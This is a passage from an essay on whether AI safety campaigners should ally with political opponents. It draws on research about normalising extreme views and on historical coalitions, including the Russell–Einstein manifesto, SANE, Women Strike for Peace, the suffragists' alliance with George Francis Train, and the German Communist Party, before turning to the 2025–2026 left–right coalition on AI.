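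The reply also doesn't justify imposing the loss on immigrants in particular. Everyone gets the same reduction in risk, but only immigrants may lose their votes. The nationalists would die in the catastrophe too, yet nobody expects them to give up their voting plan in gratitude for being saved. If a common danger is a good reason for immigrants to accept a loss, it is at least as good a reason for the nationalists to accept a smaller one. The nationalists avoid that loss because they have something to withhold, which gives them bargaining power but doesn't make the arrangement fair.

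A surgeon may perform a risky operation on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because the patient can't be asked for consent and stands to gain more from it than from any other treatment. The surgeon may not choose a riskier operation to please the hospital's biggest donor, or operate on a patient who is awake and refuses. By the same standard, a benefit to the immigrants excuses imposing a risk on them only if they are likely to gain on balance compared with the best available alternative, not just with doing nothing. The separate campaigns probably meet this condition, but the merger probably doesn't.

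Consent is more complicated here than in medicine, because a patient's refusal endangers only the patient. Neither immigrants nor nationalists can reasonably have a veto over a measure that would save everybody. But unlike an unconscious patient, immigrants can say what they think, and the safety group can ask their organisations and elected representatives before it signs anything. Their refusal should count for a great deal when the group could get most of the benefit another way.

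*Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011), also by Lepora and Goodin, examines a harder case. After the genocide of 1994, some of the perpetrators ran refugee camps and used the refugees as human shields, and the paper considers how far the international organisations working there became complicit. Those organisations were trying to help the same people whom the arrangement endangered, and the refugees' hunger was an immediate and obvious need. The benefit is much less immediate and obvious for an immigrant who receives a 1 in 5,000 reduction in the chance of extinction, and who may reasonably want to see the forecast behind that figure.

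### Who enforces the law

Some of the harm to third parties comes from the laws that left and right pass together. Spitfire News raised this problem after attending a Humans First town hall in Manhattan. Bipartisan bills need Democratic votes to pass, but the left rarely gets a say in how officials carry them out. Federal laws would probably take effect under Trump, and in Florida enforcement could fall to Governor Ron DeSantis.

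At the town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand to say they were worried about mass surveillance. Humans First also supports DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's consent before a child could have an account with a chatbot companion. To enforce that, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, and adults might have to upload their government IDs. Hackers have already accessed data of this kind, affecting tens of thousands of people.

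Spitfire News also cites the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that Blackburn co-sponsored. She strongly implied that its real purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read about LGBTQ people. A Democrat might vote for the bill to protect teenagers from technology companies and so help an official keep information from a gay teenager who needs it.

The coalition's members mostly respond by defending their choice of allies. Alex McCoy told the meeting that he had made "weird bedfellows", including people he disagrees with about practically everything else. The organisers stressed that Humans First is nonpartisan. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* who helped start the group, dismissed the backlash against age checks more crudely. None of these replies includes a safeguard against a hostile official misusing the law.

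A better answer is that every law has this problem, even one the left passes by itself, because the left's opponents will eventually hold office. A law's wording therefore matters more than who supports it. Officials have much less room to punish people they dislike under a law that requires a licence above a stated amount of computing power, with fixed conditions and a right of appeal, than under one that lets them decide which material harms children. Spitfire News has given a strong reason to refuse some joint bills, but not all of them.

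Expecting the catastrophe within five years makes the criticism harder to answer. The current administration will run the federal government until January 2029, and people who argue for the alliance because everyone may soon be dead can't reassure immigrants or gay teenagers that a friendlier administration will enforce the law properly later.

### Making the far right respectable

The World Socialist Web Site makes a different charge, that Sanders and the union leaders are "politically legitimizing the fascist right" by appearing with Bannon. Its writer, Joseph Kishore, also accuses them of trying to weaken the opposition to Trump. Speakers could make Bannon more respectable without meaning to, so the first charge doesn't depend on the second. The organisers answer that the meeting brought together "different political perspectives" to develop a common platform on AI. On this view, people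 who share the stage endorse only that platform.

Social scientists have studied how extreme views become respectable, mostly by looking at elections. For *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018 and offered each a dollar to authorise a donation to FAIR, the group John Tanton founded to reduce immigration. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, but Hillary Clinton had won the county at its centre. The researchers told half the participants about Trump's win and the other half about Clinton's. They also promised some participants anonymity and led the rest to think that other participants might learn their choice. The table shows how many authorised the donation.

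| What participants heard | Anonymous choice | Public choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's win had almost no effect on what people did anonymously, so it doesn't seem to have changed their views. It made people who already held such views more willing to show them. Fear of being seen put off about a third of the likely donors among people who heard about Clinton's win, but that fear disappeared among those who heard about Trump's.

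In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had donated to FAIR. They gave an average of $0.88 if the person had donated publicly in a place that Trump won, and about $0.80 otherwise. The share who gave nothing was also lower for those public donors, at 8% rather than around 20%. Apparently the Democrats thought that a public donor in such a place might only be going along with the neighbours. Bursztyn and colleagues warn against applying results like these directly to real elections, though a smaller study they ran around the 2016 election found a similar pattern.

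In *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, Valentim (2021) compared radical-right parties that narrowly won seats in parliament with those that narrowly missed them. Many countries give seats only to parties that win a minimum share of the vote, often 4% or 5%, and parties just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be much alike. Using 80 results from 58 elections in 21 countries, Valentim measured how much of each party's official vote people admitted to in surveys afterwards. That share was 37 to 51 percentage points higher for parties just above the threshold, which means that four or five more of every ten people who had voted for the party would tell an interviewer so.

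He found no comparable effect for centre-right parties, which suggests that people weren't just claiming to have backed a winner. In Britain, the share of UKIP voters who admitted voting for the anti-EU party rose by about 20 percentage points after it entered parliament. Across countries, the effect was stronger among people interviewed longer after the election. Valentim takes this as a sign that voters gradually learned from a party's place in parliament that supporting it had become acceptable.

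A shared stage only partly resembles either case. A conference programme doesn't show people how many of their neighbours agree with a party, as an election does. Sharing a stage is more like entering parliament, because in both cases people see a respected body accept someone it used to keep out. But parliaments sit publicly for years, while most voters never hear about a conference. Conference organisers also choose their speakers, whereas a parliament can't choose its members, so the few people who notice may read more approval into the invitation. Many of these allies also already have power. A conference can add little to a sitting senator's standing among Republicans, though it might add more among Sanders's supporters.

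The closest evidence comes from *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (Bolet and Foos, 2025), in which people heard either a weather report or audio based on real Sky News interviews with extreme-right activists in Britain and Australia. The British guest was Tommy Robinson, co-founder of the English Defence League, according to the University of Essex's *Platforming right-wing views helps normalise them* (2025). When the interviewer didn't challenge the activist, listeners agreed more with his statements and thought more of the public did too. In the British experiment, tough questioning damaged his image and weakened his effect on listeners' own opinions, but still left them thinking his views were more popular. It made little difference whether listeners believed the interview came from Sky News or YouTube.

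If the harm comes from hearing extreme views, an ally who talks only about AI does much less of it. But experiments suggest that recognition alone can help an outcast party. *Sympathizing With the Radical Right* describes a Swedish study of 1,133 people, who were more likely to sympathise with the radical right after mainstream parties recognised the Sweden Democrats. *Legitimize or Delegitimize* reports experiments in Germany and Sweden in which mainstream parties made radical-right parties seem more legitimate to voters by treating them as democratic. When the mainstream parties later reversed their position, it had little effect.

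If that also applies to campaign groups, a shared stage may be harder to take back than a grant, which a funder can stop renewing. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, that would make the contribution more serious. The host's words also matter, because praising a guest's character goes well beyond agreeing with him about AI. Kishore complains that Tegmark introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical language, praising Sanders for "the courage to speak truth to power".

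Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt (2025), in *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, found that anti-immigrant statements by mainstream politicians weakened norms of tolerance more than similar statements by radical-right politicians, apparently because the radical-right statements provoked a backlash on the left. A coalition should therefore worry less about Bannon repeating his usual opinions than about a trusted partner softening its own views to keep him happy. Safety groups that stay silent on every subject except AI can't easily challenge an ally's other views in public, so they need partners, such as unions or churches, who will.

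### Coalition as survival

The strongest case for working with threatening people comes from the left. In 1981 Bernice Johnson Reagon, a singer and veteran of the civil rights movement, spoke at the West Coast Women's Music Festival. She later published the talk as "Coalition Politics: Turning the Century", according to *Bernice Johnson Reagon's Musical Coalition Politics, 1966–81*. Many women had come to such festivals for a space of their own. Reagon told them "There is no hiding place" and, in a passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *It's Time to Leave Home* (2015), said that the time for a space that is "yours only" was almost over.

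Reagon argued that people join coalitions with others who might destroy them because they can see no other way to stay alive, and that anyone who feels comfortable probably isn't in a real coalition. She would have had little patience with a safety campaigner who rejects an ally out of distaste, or with a critic who objects to every shared platform. She also thought that people need a home to go back to and shouldn't expect the coalition to provide one, a view that fits a joint campaign much better than a merger.

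But Reagon was talking to people who would face the danger themselves. A Black woman who decides to work with white women who may harm her risks her safety in order to survive. A safety group whose members were all born citizens risks much less when it works with nationalists, because most of the danger falls on other people. Reagon's argument would support an immigrants' organisation that chose to campaign beside the nationalists for the licensing bill, but it gives much less support to a safety group that makes that choice on the immigrants' behalf. If the group wants to rely on her argument, it should invite an organisation of naturalised citizens into the coalition before it invites the nationalists, and tell that organisation who else it plans to invite.

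## How earlier movements chose their allies

The closest precedent for a coalition against extinction is the campaign for nuclear disarmament, whose members also feared that everyone might die. In the early 1950s the best-organised campaigners for a ban on the bomb were communists and their sympathisers. Most of them sided with the Soviet Union, which was building bombs as fast as it could. Others who wanted to prevent a nuclear war had to decide whether to work with them.

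### Russell and Joliot-Curie

Just before Christmas 1954, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a radio talk about the hydrogen bomb called "Man's Peril". Frédéric Joliot-Curie wrote to praise it and suggested an international conference of scientists. Joliot-Curie was a Nobel laureate, a French communist and the president of the pro-Soviet World Peace Council. Russell preferred a short declaration by a few eminent people. He told Joliot-Curie it was very important that the signatories "should have no common political complexion", according to Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*.

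Russell had attacked the Soviet government since 1920. In the late 1940s he seemed willing to coerce it into accepting international control of atomic energy, and he later wrote anti-communist booklets for a series that the British Foreign Office subsidised. Bone thinks this record gave him some protection against critics on the right, which few other peace campaigners had.

He also had rules about communist help, though he didn't always keep them. He told one correspondent that such help might be especially valuable, but he wanted to be sure of non-communist support before approaching the communist newspaper, the *Daily Worker*. When a British–Soviet friendship society invited him to speak, he compared the Soviet government to Franco's dictatorship in Spain. He wrote that he would willingly attend a meeting against going to war with Spain, but not one "intended to make people think well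 of Franco". A safety group could apply the same test when deciding whether to share a stage.

In October 1955 Bertrand Russell agreed to speak at a meeting that a pro-Soviet committee had organised in London. Lord Boyd Orr, one of its sponsors, was alarmed to learn that communists were involved. Russell replied that the communists would be using him no more than he used them, and that they were among the people who most needed to hear that nobody could win a nuclear war. At the meeting he said he was definitely opposed to communism.

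### Negotiating the manifesto

Albert Einstein liked the idea of a declaration and thought it could include "politically tinged people like Joliot" if people from the other side offset them. The hardest question was what to say about banning nuclear weapons, because each side favored terms that suited its own forces. The Soviet Union had more soldiers and fewer bombs, so it wanted a ban first. The United States and its allies wanted inspections in place before anyone disarmed, and "balanced" cuts in conventional forces to make up for their smaller armies.

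Russell privately thought that a ban would be a very important military gain for the Soviets, and that both sides would build new bombs as soon as a war began. He nevertheless added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, "though only as a first step". He admitted to the American geneticist Hermann Muller that he had done this to conciliate communist opinion. Muller signed only after Russell let him add a footnote saying that the general reduction of armaments mentioned in the text must be balanced.

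Joliot-Curie wanted changes too, and sent Russell to Eric Burhop, a physicist in London who belonged to the same left-wing federation of scientists. In early April 1955 they agreed on a draft that dropped Russell's idea of a neutral commission to study the effects of nuclear war and announced the scientific congress Joliot-Curie had wanted from the start.

Einstein signed this draft and died on 18 April. Russell heard the news while travelling and feared the plan would collapse, but then found Einstein's letter agreeing to sign waiting at his Paris hotel, as McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* recounts. From then on nobody could change the text without removing Einstein's name. Joliot-Curie accepted this when he met Russell in Paris, but went on asking for substantial changes until the night before publication. In an account reproduced on a Japanese website as *最悪の事態の回避*,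 Russell recalls that Joliot-Curie's colleague Biquard arrived from Paris at 11.30 that night, and that some time after midnight they agreed to put Joliot-Curie's objections in footnotes.

The manifesto asks whether mankind will renounce war. In a footnote, Joliot-Curie adds "as a means of settling differences between States", presumably to leave room for revolutions and wars against colonial rule. In another, he says that all countries must agree to any limits on their sovereignty. The resolution at the end, reprinted in People's World's *Today in history*, urges governments to admit that a world war cannot further their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. It does not mention banning weapons.

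Russell published the manifesto in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatures, including his own and Einstein's. He had hoped for a better political balance, but Soviet and Chinese scientists refused to sign, according to the History News Network. The only signatory from a communist country was the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. The known communists who signed, Joliot-Curie and possibly the British physicist Cecil Powell, lived in the West. That combination put some people off more than Soviet signatures would have. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he disliked communists from democratic countries but did not object to those from communist ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn refused to sign because "the eastern side" had misused peace resolutions for propaganda.

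The German chemist Otto Hahn refused as well. He and the physicist Max Born were preparing a similar declaration by Nobel laureates with Western sympathies, and he thought signing beside so many communists would harm that declaration. Born signed both. Infeld himself had told Born that a purely Western appeal, free of known communists, would be of the greatest importance. The laureates' declaration came out six days after Russell's. Russell praised it but regretted that no communists had signed, because he and Einstein had wanted to show that political opponents could agree.

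The manifesto's main practical result was the congress it had promised, which met in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957 and grew into a permanent series of meetings between scientists from the two blocs. Three Soviet scientists, one Chinese scientist and one Polish scientist attended the first. Russell had found Burhop's communist contacts very useful in arranging the congress but feared that Burhop's presence would discredit it, so he kept him off the list of official participants, and Burhop attended as staff.

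The alliance later caused problems for Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who hosted the first conference, made pro-Soviet statements and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the organisers gradually stopped taking his money. In 1961 another of the federation's newsletters summarised conclusions that disciplined Soviet delegates, far more experienced in politics than the Americans, had exploited the meetings. Pugwash survived the attacks, and McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* credits it with a crucial role in negotiating the later ban on nuclear tests.

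Russell also came to depend less on communist allies. The World Peace Council refused to condemn the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and lost much of its influence, while new and clearly independent peace groups grew. As a leader of one of them, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, he turned down a nomination for the council's peace prize and withdrew his sponsorship of its next congress.

### SANE and the senator

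The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in the United States in 1957 and campaigned mainly against nuclear tests, whose fallout was contaminating food. By mid-1958 it had about 25,000 members, according to EBSCO. In May 1960 it filled Madison Square Garden with nearly 20,000 people, as Light reported in *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (1960). The speakers included the union leader Walter Reuther, the socialist Norman Thomas, and Alf Landon, the Republican presidential candidate in 1936.

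Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat on the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate it. His subcommittee had already questioned Henry Abrams, who organised the rally. Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist, and Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, dismissed him. Dodd also pursued other campaigners. *Pauling summons indicates witch-hunt against peace* (Light, 1960) reports that the chemist Linus Pauling refused to give Dodd the names of people who had circulated a petition against the bomb.

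SANE's national leaders told Dodd they resented a congressional committee's intrusion into their affairs, but they then did much of what he wanted. They resolved to keep communists out and made the New York groups apply to the national office for new charters. The charter said that people whose party discipline or political allegiance kept them from judging totalitarian countries by the same standards as others "will not be welcome as members". This wording covered sympathisers who belonged to no party as well as members of the Communist Party.

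The sociologist Nathan Glazer was active in the peace movement and approved of the decision. In *The Peace Movement in America, 1961* (Glazer, 1961), he estimated that about 25 of perhaps 50 groups in New York had refused or would refuse to apply for charters. Three people resigned from the national boards and sponsoring committees, including Pauling and Robert Gilmore of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Glazer thought the worst loss was among young people and radical pacifists, who saw the decision as cowardice.

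A. J. Muste, a leading pacifist, was especially bitter that some of SANE's leaders had met a member of Dodd's staff. But he also opposed allying with communists. He believed a group that stated its position plainly would keep most of them out without any test, and might change the minds of those who came anyway. Glazer partly agreed that plain speaking was the better method. He thought SANE had few communists under party orders, and that the bigger problem was a larger number of members who considered the Soviet Union a superior society and drove away everyone who did not.

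It is hard to say how much damage the resolution did by itself. EBSCO says Cousins's "confused response" to Dodd compromised SANE's early success. But *From the Bottom Up* (2003), a study of SANE in New Jersey, finds that the divisions of May 1960 dated from the group's founding. Local activists were more left-wing than historians had thought, and more of them were women, while the national leaders were mostly men and more autocratic. Some of those activists might eventually have left over something else.

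Barring communists didn't end the accusations either. In March 1961 Senator James Eastland, who chaired the full subcommittee, again accused SANE of being infiltrated by communists, and cited nine chairmen of local New York groups who had declined to answer questions. A SANE official replied that it had ended those groups' charters the previous November, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, a SANE sponsor, thought the subcommittee wanted to discredit the whole disarmament movement. If so, dropping allies would probably not have satisfied it.

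SANE still had influence. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963. When the two governments and Britain agreed that summer to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, he helped to organise the public campaign for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Dodd had sponsored a resolution in favour of such a ban in May. It is unclear whether Cousins could have played this part if SANE had kept its communists. Kennedy might have found him an awkward messenger, but Cousins was also a well-known magazine editor with contacts in the Vatican, and neither his reputation nor those contacts came from SANE's decision to exclude communists.

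### Dagmar Wilson's answer

Women Strike for Peace began in 1961 with a day of demonstrations against nuclear testing in about 60 American cities. It had no formal membership and refused to exclude anyone for their political beliefs. Dagmar Wilson, the children's book illustrator who started it, did not like communism and called it a "stuffy old doctrine", according to The Nation's *Remembering Dagmar Wilson*.

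In December 1962 the House Committee on Un-American Activities held three days of hearings on the group. Several witnesses from its New York branch refused to say whether they were communists. Wilson testified last. The committee's lawyer, Alfred Nittle, began by telling her that the committee had no evidence that she had communist sympathies. He then spent much of the morning trying to find out who gave the orders. The committee's transcript, *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963), shows that he learned little. Wilson said that nobody controlled anybody and that they were all leaders. When he asked for a yes or no on whether she had coordinated the first demonstrations, she said this was hard to explain "to the masculine mind".

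Near the end, Nittle asked Wilson whether she would knowingly let a communist hold a leading position. She answered that she could not control who joined the group's efforts and did not wish to. She added that if anyone in the world stayed out of the fight, "then God help us". When he asked the same about Nazis and fascists, she replied, according to the official record, that she didn't think the group could get them. According to a footnote, reporters, committee members and staff instead remembered her saying, "If only we could get them on our side." Finally, Nittle asked whether she planned to do nothing to keep communists out of leading positions. She said "Certainly not," meaning that she would do nothing to keep them out.

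Wilson's statement is very close to the slogan about working with anyone. She gave no deadline, but argued from the size of the danger and the need for everyone's help, so her statement combines the priority and necessity versions of the argument. It also went further than her group's practice required. Women who turned up at a demonstration against fallout were joining a very loose alliance, looser than one with a Nazi in charge of the New York office would have been.

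The answer did her little harm. The chairman of the hearing thanked her and called the great majority of women in the movement absolutely patriotic. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page, under a headline that Nazis and "Reds" might aid the group, but also reported laughter and applause for her replies. *Bella Abzug and Women Strike for Peace* (Bush, 2017) quotes another newspaper's headline, "Peace Gals Make Red Hunters Look Silly". Boulton, who examined the *Times*'s coverage, attributes much of this success to the group's careful presentation of its members as ordinary mothers. They dressed well, brought their children and said they were ignorant about politics, although many had belonged to older peace groups and some came from communist families.

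### Why the comparison settles nothing

SANE and Women Strike for Peace both supported the 1963 treaty, and writers have credited each of them with helping to bring it about. The treaty is therefore not evidence that either group's membership policy worked better than the other's.

The groups also differed in too many other ways to be compared directly. SANE had charters, chapters and a national board, so someone had to answer when Dodd asked who was in charge. Women Strike for Peace had no membership to purge. SANE's leaders were mostly well-known men who wanted a hearing from officials and experts, and reporters would hardly have been charmed if Cousins had claimed ignorance of politics before a senator. The two investigations were also more than two years apart, and by 1962 the public had started to laugh at the House committee.

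The two groups were also connected. Many of the women had ties to SANE, and activists who disliked SANE's new rule could work with a group that didn't have one. The movement may have done best with both groups, one to talk to the White House and one to protest outside it. If so, each group's policy worked partly because the other had chosen differently.

Perhaps neither group mattered much. Glazer thought in 1961 that Kennedy took disarmament seriously because of his scientific advisers, and that public opinion had contributed almost nothing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened the American and Soviet governments far more than any demonstration had. To learn which policy was better, a historian would need to compare many groups that faced similar accusations at about the same time and chose differently. The historian would probably also need a better measure of success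 than a treaty that favoured everyone.

### George Francis Train

The American campaign for women's suffrage offers a clearer example of an ally who left a lasting mark. In 1867 Kansas held separate referendums on votes for Black men and votes for women. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony, who had both worked against slavery, went there to campaign for the second. They had expected support from Republicans and abolitionists, but most of their leaders decided that this was "the Negro's hour" and that women should wait. The historian Faye Dudden argues in *Fighting Chance* (2011) that money mattered too, because the abolitionist Wendell Phillips denied them a fund that had paid for their earlier work.

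In 1867 Kansas held referendums on women's suffrage and Black suffrage. The country was rewriting its constitution after the Civil War, and Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony feared that if women missed this chance, another might not come for a generation. That autumn they accepted the help of George Francis Train, a rich Democrat who wanted to be president. He spoke for women's suffrage across Kansas with Anthony and told audiences that his programme was "woman first, and Negro last". Both measures lost heavily. Women's suffrage received about 9,000 of 29,000 votes, slightly fewer than Black suffrage did.

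Stanton and Anthony believed that Train had won them Democratic votes. He may also have lost them Republican votes, but many Kansas Republicans had turned against women's suffrage before he arrived, so he probably didn't decide the result. He then paid for a lecture tour and a weekly newspaper, *The Revolution*, which the two women launched in January 1868. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote to Anthony that he was dismayed to see them associating with a "crack-brained harlequin and semi-lunatic". Stanton told another critic that it would be right to accept help from the devil himself, so long as he did not tempt them to lower their standard.

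The condition is a good one, but Stanton did not meet it. In *The Revolution* she opposed the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote because of race but still let them deny it to women, and she wrote with contempt of the Black and immigrant men who would vote before educated white women. Train was not solely to blame, because she had published similar remarks in 1865. But the alliance gave her a newspaper in which to repeat them and a partner with no reason to object.

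In May 1869 the American Equal Rights Association, which had campaigned for Black and women's suffrage together, broke apart. At its last meeting the abolitionist Stephen Foster attacked Stanton and Anthony over Train, and Frederick Douglass asked the members to support the amendment. Frances Harper, a Black writer and suffragist, said that if the country could deal with only one question, she would not want Black women to put a straw in the way of Black men. Stanton and Anthony founded a new association within days. Lucy Stone and others founded a rival one in November, and the two did not merge until 1890.

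The dispute over the amendment would probably have split the movement even without Train. Ellen DuBois, in *Feminism and Suffrage* (1978), sees some good in the split, since it gave women a movement that did not depend on Republican men. But Train made the quarrel much more bitter, and he was an unreliable funder. He left for Ireland almost as soon as the paper appeared, and the British authorities there soon jailed him. Anthony gave up the paper in 1870 with debts of about $10,000 and spent six years paying them off from her lecture fees. When New York planned a monument to Anthony and Stanton in Central Park, critics objected to their record on race, including what Train had helped them print. The sponsors added the Black campaigner Sojourner Truth before the monument was unveiled in 2020.

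### The German Communist Party

A movement can also refuse an ally it badly needs. In the last years of Germany's interwar democracy, the Weimar Republic, the German Communist Party (KPD) treated the Social Democrats as a greater enemy than the Nazis. The KPD was following the doctrine of the Communist International, which directed communist parties abroad from Moscow and called Social Democrats "social fascists". In 1931 the KPD joined the Nazis in supporting a failed referendum, started by the nationalist right, to remove the Social Democratic government of Prussia, the largest German state.

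In 1931 the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky warned German communists that fascism would roll over them like a tank, and begged them to fight beside the Social Democrats while keeping their own organisation and opinions. The party's leaders were less worried. Hermann Remmele told the German parliament that October that the communists did not fear the fascists, who would wear themselves out faster than any other government. His mistake was the opposite of the one in the short-horizon version of the argument, which gives no weight to what happens after the catastrophe. He was counting on the communists surviving fascist rule and winning afterwards.

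In the election of November 1932 the Nazis won 196 of 584 seats. The Social Democrats won 121 and the Communist Party (KPD) won 100, so together they had more than the Nazis. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The police arrested the KPD's leader, Ernst Thälmann, in March, and the SS shot him in 1944. In 1935 the Communist International reversed its policy and told communist parties to ally with socialists and liberals against fascism. By then most of the KPD's members were in prison, in exile or in hiding.

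An alliance was less promising than the two parties' seat count suggests. They were 72 seats short of a majority, and President Hindenburg, not parliament, appointed Hitler. He did so on the advice of conservatives who feared the left, and a united left might well have frightened them into acting sooner. A general strike would have been difficult with some six million people out of work, as Richard Evans notes in *The Coming of the Third Reich* (2003) when explaining why the Social Democrats did not resist the national government's seizure of Prussia in July 1932. The army could have defeated an armed uprising.

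The Social Democrats also had reasons to refuse. They governed Prussia with the Catholic Centre Party, which would hardly have accepted communists as partners. Heinrich August Winkler, in *Choosing the Lesser Evil* (1990), defends their decision to tolerate a conservative chancellor partly on the grounds that it preserved that coalition. Communists remembered that a Social Democratic government had used the right-wing militias that murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht in 1919. They also remembered that Berlin's police, under a Social Democratic chief, had killed about 30 people during banned May Day demonstrations in 1929. Eric Weitz argues in *Creating German Communism* (1997) that such experiences at home, as well as orders from Moscow, shaped the party. Even a sincere offer in 1932 would have had to overcome these obstacles within months.

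An alliance would probably have failed for these reasons, but that doesn't mean the KPD was right to refuse one. The party would have given up very little by trying, and it faced destruction if Hitler won. Trotsky proposed only a truce, not a merger, and a truce would have been worth having even if it reduced Hitler's chances by only a few percentage points.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Deadline | Form of alliance | Gain | Later cost |
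|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Joliot-Curie | None stated | A joint statement, then conferences | Lasting contact between scientists of both blocs | Accusations of helping Soviet propaganda |
| SANE | None stated, though test-ban talks were under way | Refusal to admit communists | Perhaps better access to officials | About half the New York groups, and many young activists |
| Women Strike for Peace | None stated | Open demonstrations | Numbers, and sympathy after the hearing | Little that anyone has traced |
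| Stanton, Anthony and Train | A chance to change the constitution | A shared stage, then money | A newspaper for about two years | A more bitter split, debts and a damaged name |
| The KPD | Hitler's rise to power, which it underestimated | Refusal of any alliance with the Social Democratic leaders | Purity of doctrine | The party's destruction, which an alliance might not have prevented |

The nuclear campaigners feared extinction but did not accept the worst terms. The manifesto says that the bomb may end the human race but doesn't say when, and The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* summarises its warning as "sooner or later". Some people did give dates, such as the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who said in December 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most. The ten years passed without a nuclear attack, and the campaigners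 lived to hear what people said about their allies. The suffragists expected no catastrophe but made the most damaging bargain of the five, so a closing political opportunity seems to be enough to make people desperate.

The form of the alliance explains more. Russell and Joliot-Curie signed a one-page public statement with their disagreements noted at the bottom. Train paid for a weekly newspaper, which had to cover the question on which he and the abolitionists disagreed most. Russell also balanced his communists with other signatories. Stanton and Anthony took on Train just as their older allies were leaving, so they had nobody of equal influence to balance him. The population-control movement had a similar weakness when it gave John Tanton senior posts.

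The historical record is biased, and more detail about these five cases would not correct that. Historians write about alliances that caused a scandal and refusals that preceded a disaster. A peace group that turned away an unpleasant volunteer in 1958 with no ill effects left them nothing to write about. Churchill's pact with Stalin is famous largely because the Allies won the war. A safety group can use these well-known cases to see how an alliance goes wrong, but not to estimate how often that happens.

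These cases do show that some alliances are much harder to leave than others. Russell withdrew his sponsorship of the World Peace Council's congress by writing a letter, while Anthony lectured for six years to pay off her newspaper's debt.

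## The left–right coalition on AI, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, the American coalition on AI moved from a short public statement to a conference, as Russell and Joliot-Curie had done. Part of the coalition also formed a single organisation with staff from both sides, which Russell and Joliot-Curie had avoided. The organisation split less than two months after it began holding public meetings.

Left and right were already in considerable agreement on AI before anyone tried to organise it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the vote followed a public outcry.

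### Miller's speech to conservatives

Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025 and later posted the text of his speech as geoffreymiller. In the post, he wrote that most AI safety advocates lean left and were wasting an opportunity by ignoring possible allies on the right, even though Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, many of them Trump administration staff. The other speakers included the director of national intelligence and three senators.

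Miller began with extinction and put his own p(doom) well above 50%. But he told the audience that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" by this risk, so he spent most of the speech on what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived: education, work, marriage and religion. He wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to shun its developers as traitors to the nation and apostates from the faith. He also rejected the idea of a race with China, because he thought both countries were heading for the same disaster and Xi Jinping might be persuaded to stop.

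Miller was honest about his main fear and gave listeners reasons of their own to share his conclusion. He also appealed to fears they already had, saying that anyone worried about immigrants "out-breeding our native populations" should wait and see how fast AIs can copy themselves. That line may have helped him persuade the audience, but it treated a hostile idea about immigrants as common ground.

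On LessWrong, Kaj Sotala objected that Miller had named "rationalists", the usual word for LessWrong's own community, among the enemies of religion. Sotala expected this to make sympathetic listeners discount the people who had worked hardest on the technical problem. He also asked what would stop liberals from supporting AI once they heard conservatives attack it as a leftist, globalist project. The speech was meant to prevent this kind of partisan coding but could have encouraged it. Sotala suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were alarmed about chatbots replacing human relationships, and that the two sides agreed on this.

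Miller replied that he too wanted to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. He said he had talked about work and marriage because conservatives care about them, and would talk to liberals about inequality. Politicians often tailor their arguments this way, and it needn't be dishonest. But it works best when each audience hears only its own version, and Miller had put the conservative version online, where liberals could see it too.

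Another reader thought the first task was to give people an accurate picture of the risks, and that stigma should fall on those responsible for building superintelligence, not on everyone "associated" with it. Miller largely agreed, but he still thought elections and regulation would be too slow by themselves, so he argued that shaming developers was necessary. He wanted conservative allies for the more ordinary reason that conservatives were in power.

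### Two statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Signing committed them to nothing else. Because the statement proposed a specific policy, a socialist and a nationalist who both signed it had at least agreed on what they wanted to stop.

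The institute then tried to reach a broader agreement. About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. Nguyen puts the meeting early in the month, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates it to 26 to 28 January. Max Tegmark had invited the participants after a trial meeting in Manhattan, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in.

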